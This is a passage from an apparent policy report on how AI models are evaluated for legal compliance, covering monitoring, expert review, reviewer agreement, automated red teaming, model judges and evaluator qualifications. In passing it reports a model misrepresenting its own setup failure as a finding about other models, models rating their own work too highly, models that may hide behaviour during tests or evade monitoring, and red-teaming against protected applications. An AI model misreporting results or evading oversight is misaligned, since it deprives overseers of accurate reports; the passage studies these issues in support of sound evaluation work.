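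Anthropic has asked newer models to continue real conversations in which users had told older models about suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time and Opus 4.1 36 percent. These conversations are more realistic than invented ones, but they come from users who chose to share them through the feedback button, who may not be typical.

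#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring is the only one of these methods that shows how often each situation arises among real users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reviews 87 papers and the views of participants in three workshops. It divides monitoring into six kinds: whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people experience it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. A provider that tracks only crashes and attacks would therefore miss most of the harms in this section.

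Rao and colleagues mainly describe problems, because few monitoring methods have been validated. Companies share little information about incidents, and logs are hard to keep when a product runs across several companies' infrastructure. There is also no settled view on who should monitor, how often, and how much of the checking people should do. On 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed the use of data on real-world use with signatories of the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, these data could complement evaluations from before release.

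Monitoring can detect a harm only if it leaves a trace that the provider can see. The Ash audit could check whether a user received crisis information, but not whether the user called the number or was all right the next day. It also covered only users who had agreed to share their data. Discrimination is even harder to detect, since a provider usually doesn't know its users' race and may have good privacy reasons not to ask. Monitoring also finds a harm only after it has reached someone, which is tolerable for a poor restaurant recommendation but not for help with a biological weapon.

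### Outputs or consequences: a checklist

A legal requirement concerns outputs if a person can tell whether a model has met it by reading what the model produced. It concerns consequences if the answer depends on what happens to people, or probably would. Before choosing a test, a provider can ask the following questions about each duty:

1. **What does the legal text regulate?** "Content" or "inform" usually points to outputs, and "impact", "risk" or "well-being" to consequences. "Evaluate" or "document" points to the provider's own conduct, for which the main evidence is records.
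2. **Does the verdict depend on who the user is?** Have graders assess 50 outputs with and without a user profile. If many verdicts change, the duty concerns consequences.
3. **Can a single output break the rule?** If only a pattern can, compare groups of users and calculate how many conversations that requires.
4. **Would a different system prompt, tool or safeguard change the verdict?** If so, test the complete product as well as the bare model.
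5. **Would another language or country change it?** If so, test there, with graders who know the language and the local rules.
6. **Does somebody have to act on the output before anyone is harmed?** If so, find out how well people can use it, for example with an uplift study.

Questions 4 and 5 can apply to a duty about outputs too, because they determine where to test. Here is how the checklist works for some of the requirements in this report and one from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines:

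| Requirement | What it concerns | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban on content that incites subversion | Outputs | A large sample of graded answers |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | Outputs of the complete system | Tests in the finished product, in every language it supports |
| No disparate treatment | A pattern of outputs | Identical requests that differ only in a protected characteristic |
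| No disparate impact | Consequences | Results of real decisions, separately for each group |
| Assessing serious negative consequences for users' physical and mental well-being (Digital Services Act) | Consequences | User profiles, long conversations, monitoring and clinical judgement |
| Keeping the risk of biological attacks acceptable | Consequences | Capability tests, uplift studies and expert judgement about likely attackers |
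| Documenting adversarial testing under Article 55 | The provider's conduct | Complete test records |

One law can take up several rows if it imposes several duties. Discrimination law, for example, may prohibit both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A provider that has run 10,000 paired requests has good evidence about disparate treatment but little about disparate impact, so it should go through the checklist separately for each duty.

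## Organising an expert review and what it adds

To check compliance with a duty about consequences, someone has to judge what a model's output would lead to. A regulator can rely on that judgement only if the provider has organised the review well. Suppose the provider in the hacking example hires six security testers to decide whether its model would give attackers serious help. The testers need a clear question, a set of cases, access to the model and enough time. They should judge the cases separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on and write down their reasons.

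### Scope and risk scenarios

Reviewers need a more specific brief than "check the model for cyber risk". Under the Code of Practice, providers draw up risk scenarios, which describe how a systemic risk from the model might materialise. A useful scenario names the attacker, the target and the point at which the model helps. For example, two competent programmers in a criminal gang might use the model to study new security patches, work out which flaws the patches fix, and attack hospitals that haven't installed them yet. This scenario is realistic, since an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) has already done a similar task. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the model, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

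The scenario determines how the testers work. In the European Commission's text of the Code, Appendix 3.2 requires evaluation teams to match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the tools the model is likely to have in real use. If the attackers are two competent programmers, testers who only type a few questions into a chat window would not meet that standard. The scenario also shows which facts matter. If hospitals usually install patches within four days and the gang would need two weeks to build an attack with the model, this route poses little threat.

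Either the provider or the reviewers can write the scenarios. The provider knows the model best, and fixed scenarios make models easier to compare. But Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that even a very thorough search of a predefined set of harms can't reveal a harm the developers left out. In a current open-weight model, Gaikwad found harms that English benchmarks missed but non-English prompts revealed. The paper recommends evaluators who work in a different setting from the developers. A sensible compromise is to give reviewers the provider's scenarios and reserve perhaps a fifth of their time for scenarios of their own.

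A review can also cover how the company works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure in which outsiders interview the people involved in a system, from managers to those it affects, and rate both the development process and its results against a table of good practice. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, which is encouraging, although the researchers ran both trials themselves. Interviews are especially useful for Article 55, which largely concerns the provider's conduct. For example, reviewers can see from a log that a test raised an alarm, but they have to ask the staff why they released the model anyway.

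### Choosing the cases

A case is whatever a reviewer judges as a unit, such as a conversation, the log of an agent's work or a chapter of documentation. Suppose the provider has 10,000 test conversations, 50 of which contain serious help for an attacker. A random sample of 200 would include one of the 50 on average, and more than a third of samples would include none. If a judge model picked the 200 most suspicious conversations instead, the testers might see 40 of the 50, but not the ten the model missed. Random cases are therefore right for estimating how common a problem is, while suspicious cases are better for finding out how bad it can get. Reviewers can use both kinds if they report them separately.

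Developers often save expert time by escalating only difficult cases. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to make a medical model safer, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks over two months. A smaller expert panel then examined the 6.4 percent of items that the model had failed five times. However, an item never reaches the panel if its reference answer is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer.

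Expert reviews also tend to be small. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a panel reviewed 89 tasks and put 34 of the model answers in the worst category. That is 38 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 49 percent. Halving the width of the interval would take about 360 tasks. A sample of 89 can establish that a serious problem exists, but it is too small to show that the problem is slightly less common in a new model than in an old one.

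### Access and time

Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what a provider should give the teams that evaluate its model, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to external evaluators:

- **Access to the model.** As appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input), its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and its logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word or word fragment). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that hasn't learned to refuse.
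- **Information.** Evaluators get the model's specifications and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time.** They need enough to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluation. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.
- **Other resources.** These include computing power for long and repeated runs, adequate staff, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

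Providers must also not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. This helps to keep test questions secret.

The 20 days are a guide figure, and evaluators have often had much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can try existing prompts and public benchmarks, but will often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually don't have time to design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat a run that failed. A team that spends its only week fixing a faulty test environment may report that the model failed at hacking when the model was never properly tested.

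The best argument for a shorter review period is that models keep changing, so testers who get the model four weeks before release may examine a different version from the one the public gets. Longer reviews also take up more of the provider's staff time and can delay a launch. A provider can reduce the first problem by giving testers a nearly final version for four weeks, then having them repeat their most revealing cases on the release version. Repeating those cases might take two or three days.

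Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal: the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
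| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internals, such as word probabilities, and can train the model further on their own data | Substantial: the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can study and change the model's internal states and adapt how it trains | Comprehensive: full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

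Deeper access can make a result much more certain. If testers are worried about a particular output that the model gives once in 100,000 tries, they would probably need tens of thousands of attempts to see it with black-box access. With access to probabilities, they can estimate the chance directly by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word. Testers who can train the model further can also bring out abilities that its refusals hide. Access to the developer's internal information helps too. The evaluation organisation METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, whereas a full internal report would have let it check.

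The main argument against deep access is security. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a real attack. Providers can limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts or having evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with the problem, and note that other industries already use them. Some technical methods that would let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow for very large computations.

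The level of access that the law requires is less clear. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a provider could call black-box access appropriate even though the Code's own list includes activations and gradients. The safest approach is to choose access based on the claim that the review has to support. A doctor judging whether medical advice is dangerous needs whole conversations but has little use for gradients. A researcher looking for behaviour that the model hides during tests may need several weeks of access to its internals.

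### Independent first judgements

Each tester should judge a case alone before hearing what the others think, because an opinion given after a confident colleague has spoken is no longer independent evidence. The provider should also hide the judge model's grade from the testers and, when they compare two models, the models' names. Discussing practice cases in a training session beforehand can clear up misunderstandings early without influencing the real judgements.

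Independent judgements also make it possible to measure how well the reviewers agree. Suppose two testers each decide whether 100 answers would seriously help an attacker:

| | Tester B: serious help | Tester B: no serious help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester A: serious help** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Tester A: no serious help** | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But two people who gave verdicts at random, at the same rates as these testers, would agree on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 of them, or 80.4 percent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the testers achieved:

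kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49, which people usually call moderate. If each tester had found half of the answers dangerous and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa can therefore result from a rare problem as well as from careless reviewers, so a report should include the full table. In this table, at least one tester saw serious help in 16 answers, but both saw it in only six.

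For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored model answers about mental health. The overall ICC was 0.269, so about 27 percent of the variation came from differences between the answers. The ICC was lowest, at 0.087, for whether the answer kept to proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers. The experts also disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, where a regulator most needs reliable scores.

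More reviewers can help. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.269, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.52. The average of nine has a reliability of about 0.77, just above the usual standard of 0.75 for measures that inform clinical decisions. But the experts in that study disagreed systematically because they followed different clinical approaches. An average of nine would be more stable, but it would depend on how many experts from each approach the provider had hired.

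Experts can also disagree because of the cases they are given. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each of a set of simulated counselling sessions. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 on four measures and 0.03 on a fifth. The fifth measure covered a skill that the experts rarely saw, because the simulated clients put up so little resistance. Paying for more experts would not have been worthwhile until the clients were rewritten to resist more.

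Raters agree much more on narrow questions. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) had raters look for specific kinds of empathy and emotion in what people said during therapy. ICCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 for empathy and from 0.66 to 0.80 for emotions. A provider can therefore improve agreement by replacing "Is this answer dangerous?" with questions such as "Does the code run?" and "Would a patched system stop it?". If the questions become too narrow, though, the experts end up doing checks that a script could do. It is better to ask the narrow questions first and then require an overall judgement.

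Individual reviewers may also be strict or lenient. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), six people with legal training scored 120 documents for compliance with the AI Act, three to each document. One reviewer's scores had a bias of −0.92 on the five-point scale and another's +0.60. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for several reviewers, was 0.651 for the whole group and 0.786 without those two. The researchers rightly kept all the scores, because dropping inconvenient reviewers after seeing their verdicts is a form of cherry-picking. A provider can instead use practice cases to find out which reviewers are strict or lenient, then spread them evenly over the real cases.

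A reviewer's standard may also drift. After 150 alarming transcripts, the next one may look mild, and a tired reviewer may skim the last 20. There is little evidence on how much this matters in reviews of AI models, but checking for it takes little work. The provider can show each reviewer the cases in a different random order, then repeat ten early cases near the end. If a reviewer changes the verdict on four of the ten, the other late verdicts need rechecking.

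### Disagreements and written reasons

After recording their first judgements, the reviewers can discuss the cases on which they differ. Some disagreements come from mistakes, for example if one reviewer didn't notice that the model's attack code targets software nobody uses any more. Others are differences of opinion, and there are several ways to handle them.

One way to handle disagreement between experts is to drop the disputed cases. The *SafeMed-R1* panel removed or rewrote items on which the clinicians couldn't agree. That makes sense for training data but would be a bad way to judge compliance, because the hardest cases would disappear from the record. Another way is to take the median, as Marino and colleagues did. In their most divisive case, three legal experts rated a credit-scoring system's compliance with the Act's risk-management rules at 1, 5 and 5, where 1 means compliance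 is very unlikely and 5 means it is very likely. The median is 5, which doesn't show that one expert thought compliance very unlikely.

A third expert can break a tie, but may share one side's assumptions. The most useful record includes the first judgements, any changes after discussion and the remaining disagreements. If most testers consider the risk acceptable but one describes a plausible attack that the others can't rule out, the provider should test that attack before taking a vote.

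Written reasons let others check a reviewer's judgement. They should identify the evidence, the scenario, the reasoning that connects them, and what would change the reviewer's mind. For example, a reviewer might write, "The model found the flaw in three of five attempts, but each time it needed a hint that a gang wouldn't have. I would change my view if it succeeded without one." Another tester can check that claim in an afternoon, but couldn't check a bare score of 2 out of 5. Short, structured reasons are easier to compare, while free text lets reviewers raise problems that the form doesn't cover. Organisers can ask for both without adding much work.

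### What experts can do that a fixed test can't

Experts can investigate unexpected results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their word limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return any answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities, but Epoch's researchers traced them to the setup. A fixed script would have counted the blank answers correctly without identifying their cause.

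Expert reviewers can also judge how serious an error is. The 89 tasks in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* included false information that might mislead a model. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers from seven countries found that about 75 of the answers were wrong. A test of correctness would have counted these errors equally, but the panel judged that 34 relied on the false information and could cause serious harm, while about 41 had low or moderate potential for harm. Because the misinformation was planted, these figures don't measure how often models fail ordinary patients.

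Experts also apply legal standards to facts. Suppose a provider's documentation states that a human operator can override every decision of a system that screens job applicants. A keyword check would find the word "override" and pass the documentation. A lawyer would ask how many decisions the operator sees in an hour, how often anyone has overridden one, and what happened to the person who did. If the operator has only four seconds for each applicant, they could rarely use this power in practice.

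Experts can also question the test itself. In October 2026, Epoch published reviews of some benchmarks. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four others because it had too little information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In medicine, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) criticises most automated evaluations for using exam questions and simulated cases to test knowledge and diagnostic reasoning, instead of testing the harm that a recommendation could do.

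*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) collects figures that suggest this difference matters. The medical model Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 percent on a benchmark of exam questions. But the NOHARM study found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases across 20 language models and four clinical tools. In a separate review, physicians found that 5 to 13 percent of chatbots' answers to real patients were unsafe. These studies tested different models on different questions, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the change of method.

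#### When hand-grading separates two models

For a more direct comparison, Epoch gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research or designing a graphic, and people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a company choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed this difference. None of the six models in the comparison met the employee standard.

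The gap doesn't prove that people grade better than software, because the tasks also differed from benchmark questions. The two causes are hard to separate, since much of this work is difficult to grade without people. There are also few tasks. Epoch's October round had only 11, so going from complete failure to complete success on one task would raise a model's simple average by nine points. In that round, the two companies' previous models tied at 65 percent.

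Expert grading can be strict and still show rapid progress. Hong and colleagues at Epoch explain that a score of 65 percent is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. A large freelance-work benchmark applies a similar test, in which people compare a model's work on each project with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model passed on 15.8 percent of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out.

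### Expert and automated red teaming

Automation competes most directly with experts in red teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out that people are expensive and slow, and can't try every variation. A program can send thousands of requests overnight. The published comparisons mostly favour automation when the goal is clear in advance.

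The largest study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break 30 protected language-model applications on a public platform. Users who automated at least part of an attack eventually solved the challenge in 241 of 347 cases, or 69.5 percent. Those who worked by hand succeeded in 47.6 percent of cases, but had more successes in total, roughly 3,000, because far more people worked that way. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

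This overstates what automation adds. Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and persistent than those who can't. Someone who typed three messages and gave up counts as a manual failure. The manual group were also ordinary users of the platform, not experts appointed by a provider. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which runs the platform. Most importantly, every challenge had a defined goal, so nobody had to work out what kind of harm to look for. As Gaikwad argues, such a comparison shows who searches a given space better, but not who would notice that the space is too small.

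*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) comes closer to a comparison with experts. It presents a tool that writes security tests for computer code, and compares those tests with ones that human experts wrote for the same tasks. In six scenarios, the tool found attacks that the experts had missed. In 164 instances, the experts' tests detected a weakness that the tool's tests did not. In 23 percent of those, or about 38, the tool had looked for the right weakness but tried a different attack. The two counts use different units, so they can't be used to judge which did better overall. But the tool and the experts each found problems the other missed, which is a good reason to use both.

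Experts also need to check automated findings. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested programs that search for ways to make an AI agent misuse its tools. The most elaborate single program reported 26 findings, of which five were real attacks. Three simpler programs with the same starting point reported seven, three of them real, and three with different strategies reported 16, two of them real. If an expert needs 30 minutes to check each finding, checking the 26 takes 13 hours, or almost two days of skilled work. A provider that submits the unchecked count may greatly overstate how vulnerable its model is.

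In the hacking example, testers could sensibly invent new kinds of attack, have a program try thousands of variations on each, and then verify what it finds. Mulla and colleagues recommend much the same combination. In their data, however, users who mixed manual and automated sessions succeeded less often (63.1 percent) than those who used only automation (76.9 percent). This may be because people switch methods when a challenge is hard, but the result still means that the case for combining the two methods rests more on coverage than on success rates.

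### Could a model replace the reviewers?

Cost is the main reason to try automating expert review. Six testers working for 20 business days at €1,000 a day each would cost €120,000. That is very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model, but a lot for a small company. For high-risk systems, Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for each compliance assessment, and of up to 17 percent of a project's total cost. Experts are also scarce. Marino and colleagues found so few AI Act experts willing to do long annotation work that they widened their search to people with legal training.

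AIReg-Bench tests whether a language model can do the lawyers' part of a review. It consists of 120 excerpts from technical documentation for invented high-risk systems in eight areas, including exam supervision, hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Legal experts rated the probability that each excerpt showed compliance, on a scale from 1 to 5, and explained their ratings. Ten language models then did the same task.

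The models' agreement with the median expert ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.849 for GPT-5 and 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Gemini's score was within one point of the median for all but seven documents. Some models were too generous. For instance, o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert for 54.2 percent of the documents and a lower one for only 1.7 percent. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but worsened its agreement with the median expert. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

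Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' alpha of 0.651 are different statistics, so the higher figure does not show that Gemini agrees with the experts better than they agree with each other. Gemini was also compared with the median of three experts, which is easier to match than a single expert because it reduces the effect of individual quirks. The experts' moderate agreement also limits what the benchmark can prove. No court or regulator has confirmed that the median is correct, and Marino and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot of how people understood the law in September 2025.

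The other major limitation is that the documents were artificial. Companies rarely publish this kind of documentation, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write it. The model first planned how each system should comply with or breach the article, then wrote an excerpt to fit. The legal experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5. But a flaw that a model has put in a short text may be easier for another model to find than one that a company has hidden in 400 pages or not mentioned at all. Real assessments also involve source code, interviews and long exchanges between lawyers and engineers.

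A provider could also tailor its documentation to get a favourable assessment from the model that reviews it. A reviewer who works only from documents, whether a person or a model, can't tell whether they are true. But if a provider writes that it tested its model for four weeks, a reviewer with access can ask for the logs.

Models are less reliable at judging quality or harm on an absolute scale. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four judge models scored responses for empathy and helpfulness. Their consistency in ranking the responding models was fairly high, at 0.73 to 0.91, but their agreement on the actual scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.74. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a worse result, an alpha of 0.042 across judge models, which is close to chance. A judge model may therefore be able to identify the more dangerous of two answers but not determine whether either is acceptable,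 which is what a legal duty usually depends on.

*No-Harm-Jury* tries to get around this with a panel of models, which gave 35 scores to each of 2,849 medical answers, or 99,715 in total. No group of doctors could match that volume at a reasonable price. A panel reduces the influence of one odd judge, but it can't correct a mistake that all its members share. The counselling study suggests that this is a real concern. Its experts criticised shallow emotional reflection and a tendency to direct the client, while the models often gave high scores for a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick planning. Hong reports that in Epoch's tests, models rated their own output above better work by people. A provider that let its model grade itself would have missed the shortfall that the human graders found.

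The evidence supports using models to check documents against clear criteria and to rank cases so that experts see the worst ones first. It doesn't support relying on models alone to judge whether a harm is serious enough to matter, or whether the review addresses the right question. Models can also assist experts, ideally after the experts have recorded their first judgements, but a provider can't assume that experts will use the help. In the randomised study that accompanied NOHARM, many physicians made little real use of one of the strongest models available and missed much of the benefit.

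## What reviewers are required to know

If the provider in the hacking example relies on six security testers, a regulator may ask why it chose those six. The EU's Code of Practice has detailed criteria for such testers, and other rules cover government advisers, certifiers and auditors. The rules call for different combinations of credentials (such as a doctorate), experience, a proven method, and safeguards in the reviewer's organisation, such as secure computers. Some reviewers examine a model, others a finished system, and others how a company manages its AI. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another.

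### Evaluation teams under the Code

Appendix 3.4 of the Code, in the European Commission's text, covers the teams that evaluate a model during a full risk assessment. Each team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the systemic risk in question. For cyber offence, that might mean people who can get the best performance out of a language model working with people who know how criminals break into hospital networks. The appendix gives three "indicative" qualifications, any of which can show either kind of expertise:

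1. a doctorate, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
2. having designed or developed a model evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
3. three years of work in a field directly relevant to the risk or, if that field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

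The duty to combine expertise falls on the team, so nobody has to be both a virologist and a machine-learning engineer. But the appendix doesn't specify how many members need a listed qualification. A provider could add one professor of computer security to a team of nine students and argue that the team qualifies. A regulator could test that argument by asking what the professor did. If the students designed and ran the tests and the professor only read the final draft, the evaluation had little expert input.

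None of the three qualifications guarantees that someone can evaluate a current model. A person who finished a thesis on network security in 2010 and then went into management still has a relevant doctorate. Three years of work in the field don't show that someone did the job well. Having designed an evaluation method is the qualification closest to the reviewer's task, but someone who invented a benchmark may be less likely than others to notice its flaws.

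These criteria don't apply to the light tests during development, so a junior engineer can set up the nightly hacking exercises. They seem to apply to the benchmarks that can exempt a new model from external evaluation, because the Code requires providers to run those benchmarks under Measure 3.2, and Appendix 3 sets the rules for evaluations under that measure in a full assessment. This makes sense, because a badly run benchmark could remove the only outside check on the model.

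### External evaluators, and what happens if nobody qualifies

Appendix 3.5 sets three conditions for independent external evaluators. They must:

- have significant expertise in the subject of the risk, and be technically skilled and experienced in evaluating models;
- have appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external;
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to it.

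The first condition doesn't mention degrees, but it is stricter than Appendix 3.4 in requiring external evaluators to have experience evaluating models. A team can have every qualification on the 3.4 list without that experience. A group of excellent biologists, for example, would have to recruit someone who had it.

The security condition may exclude small groups. A university lab with two researchers might know more about online manipulation than anyone else but have no security staff. The provider could solve part of this problem by having such researchers work on its own premises.

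If the provider can't find a suitable external evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but only if it started searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the provider's own testers get the model to evade monitoring in 4 percent of attempts, and its limit is 5 percent. With no outside team to check whether better testers could reach 8 percent, the provider should hesitate to call that result acceptable.

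A call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks, even if the provider signs a contract the day the call closes. A provider that starts looking a month before release can't finish both in time, and it would have trouble arguing that it searched early.

The exception is necessary, since otherwise a shortage of evaluators could block every release. It also gives the provider a lot of influence, because the provider first judges who is adequately qualified. The provider could read the criteria so strictly that no candidate qualifies and no external evaluation takes place, or so loosely that it can appoint a friendly but weak evaluator. Raising the required qualifications could therefore mean fewer outside evaluations, especially for loss of control, where the field is young and few people have a track record. The AI Office has held a workshop on these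 criteria and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel that supports the AI Office has broader entry criteria, because its members help to enforce the whole Act. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission looks for up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise, independence from AI providers, impartiality, and the ability to work diligently and accurately. Expertise in fundamental rights, equality or a sector that uses AI can also count. The regulation doesn't specify a degree or a number of years of experience, and leaves the detailed criteria to each public call for applications. Candidates may include a statement from a national authority attesting to their expertise.

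If suitable people apply, the panel must also include at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. This reserves up to 30 of the 60 places, and no more than 12 can go to people from elsewhere. A panel that advises on law for the whole EU needs the legitimacy of broad representation, but the rule means the 60 members won't necessarily be the 60 strongest applicants.

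For each task, the Commission may appoint one panel member to lead and two to contribute, partly for their expertise. Their knowledge matters more for the result than the average quality of the panel. Members may evaluate general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf, and national authorities can ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, so the panel deals with both models and systems.

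### Certifiers of systems and management processes

Notified bodies are organisations that EU countries designate to certify products, and they will certify some high-risk AI systems. Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff at all times. These staff must have experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements for such systems. A notified body may subcontract work, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge that work. It must also be independent of the provider, keep information confidential and carry liability insurance.

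Article 31 sets requirements for a notified body as an organisation and does not list qualifications for each employee. Notified bodies have no role in showing that a general-purpose model complies with Article 55. Many high-risk systems, including most used in hiring, don't need a notified body either, because the provider may do the assessment itself.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These systems are a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, so that auditors understand AI as well as auditing. An auditor might check that the provider has named someone to approve releases and that this person reviews the test results. The provider could earn a certificate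 and still have a model that writes working ransomware. The certificate is useful evidence about the provider's conduct, but it doesn't show that anyone competent has tested the model.

### American laws of 2026

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys US plans from lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. It warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people agree little about the main risks. Both problems make it hard to specify what an assessor should know, and the new state laws mostly leave the details open.

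Illinois went furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. It requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models. On that wording, an accounting firm could meet the experience requirement by having hired such specialists before, even if its partners know little about AI.

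The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. This is more like auditing management processes than testing a model, but the auditor needs to understand model safety to judge whether the developer's account is plausible. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Unlike the EU's Code, the Illinois audit clause has no exception for a developer that looks for a qualified auditor and can't find one.

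California passed two laws in September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their qualifications and submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. This is the clearest American requirement for a demonstrated method. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is independent. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law doesn't oblige any company to hire one of these organisations.

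The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. Exempting them from independence rules may be reasonable, since they already answer to a professional board, but an accountancy licence is no evidence that someone understands language models.

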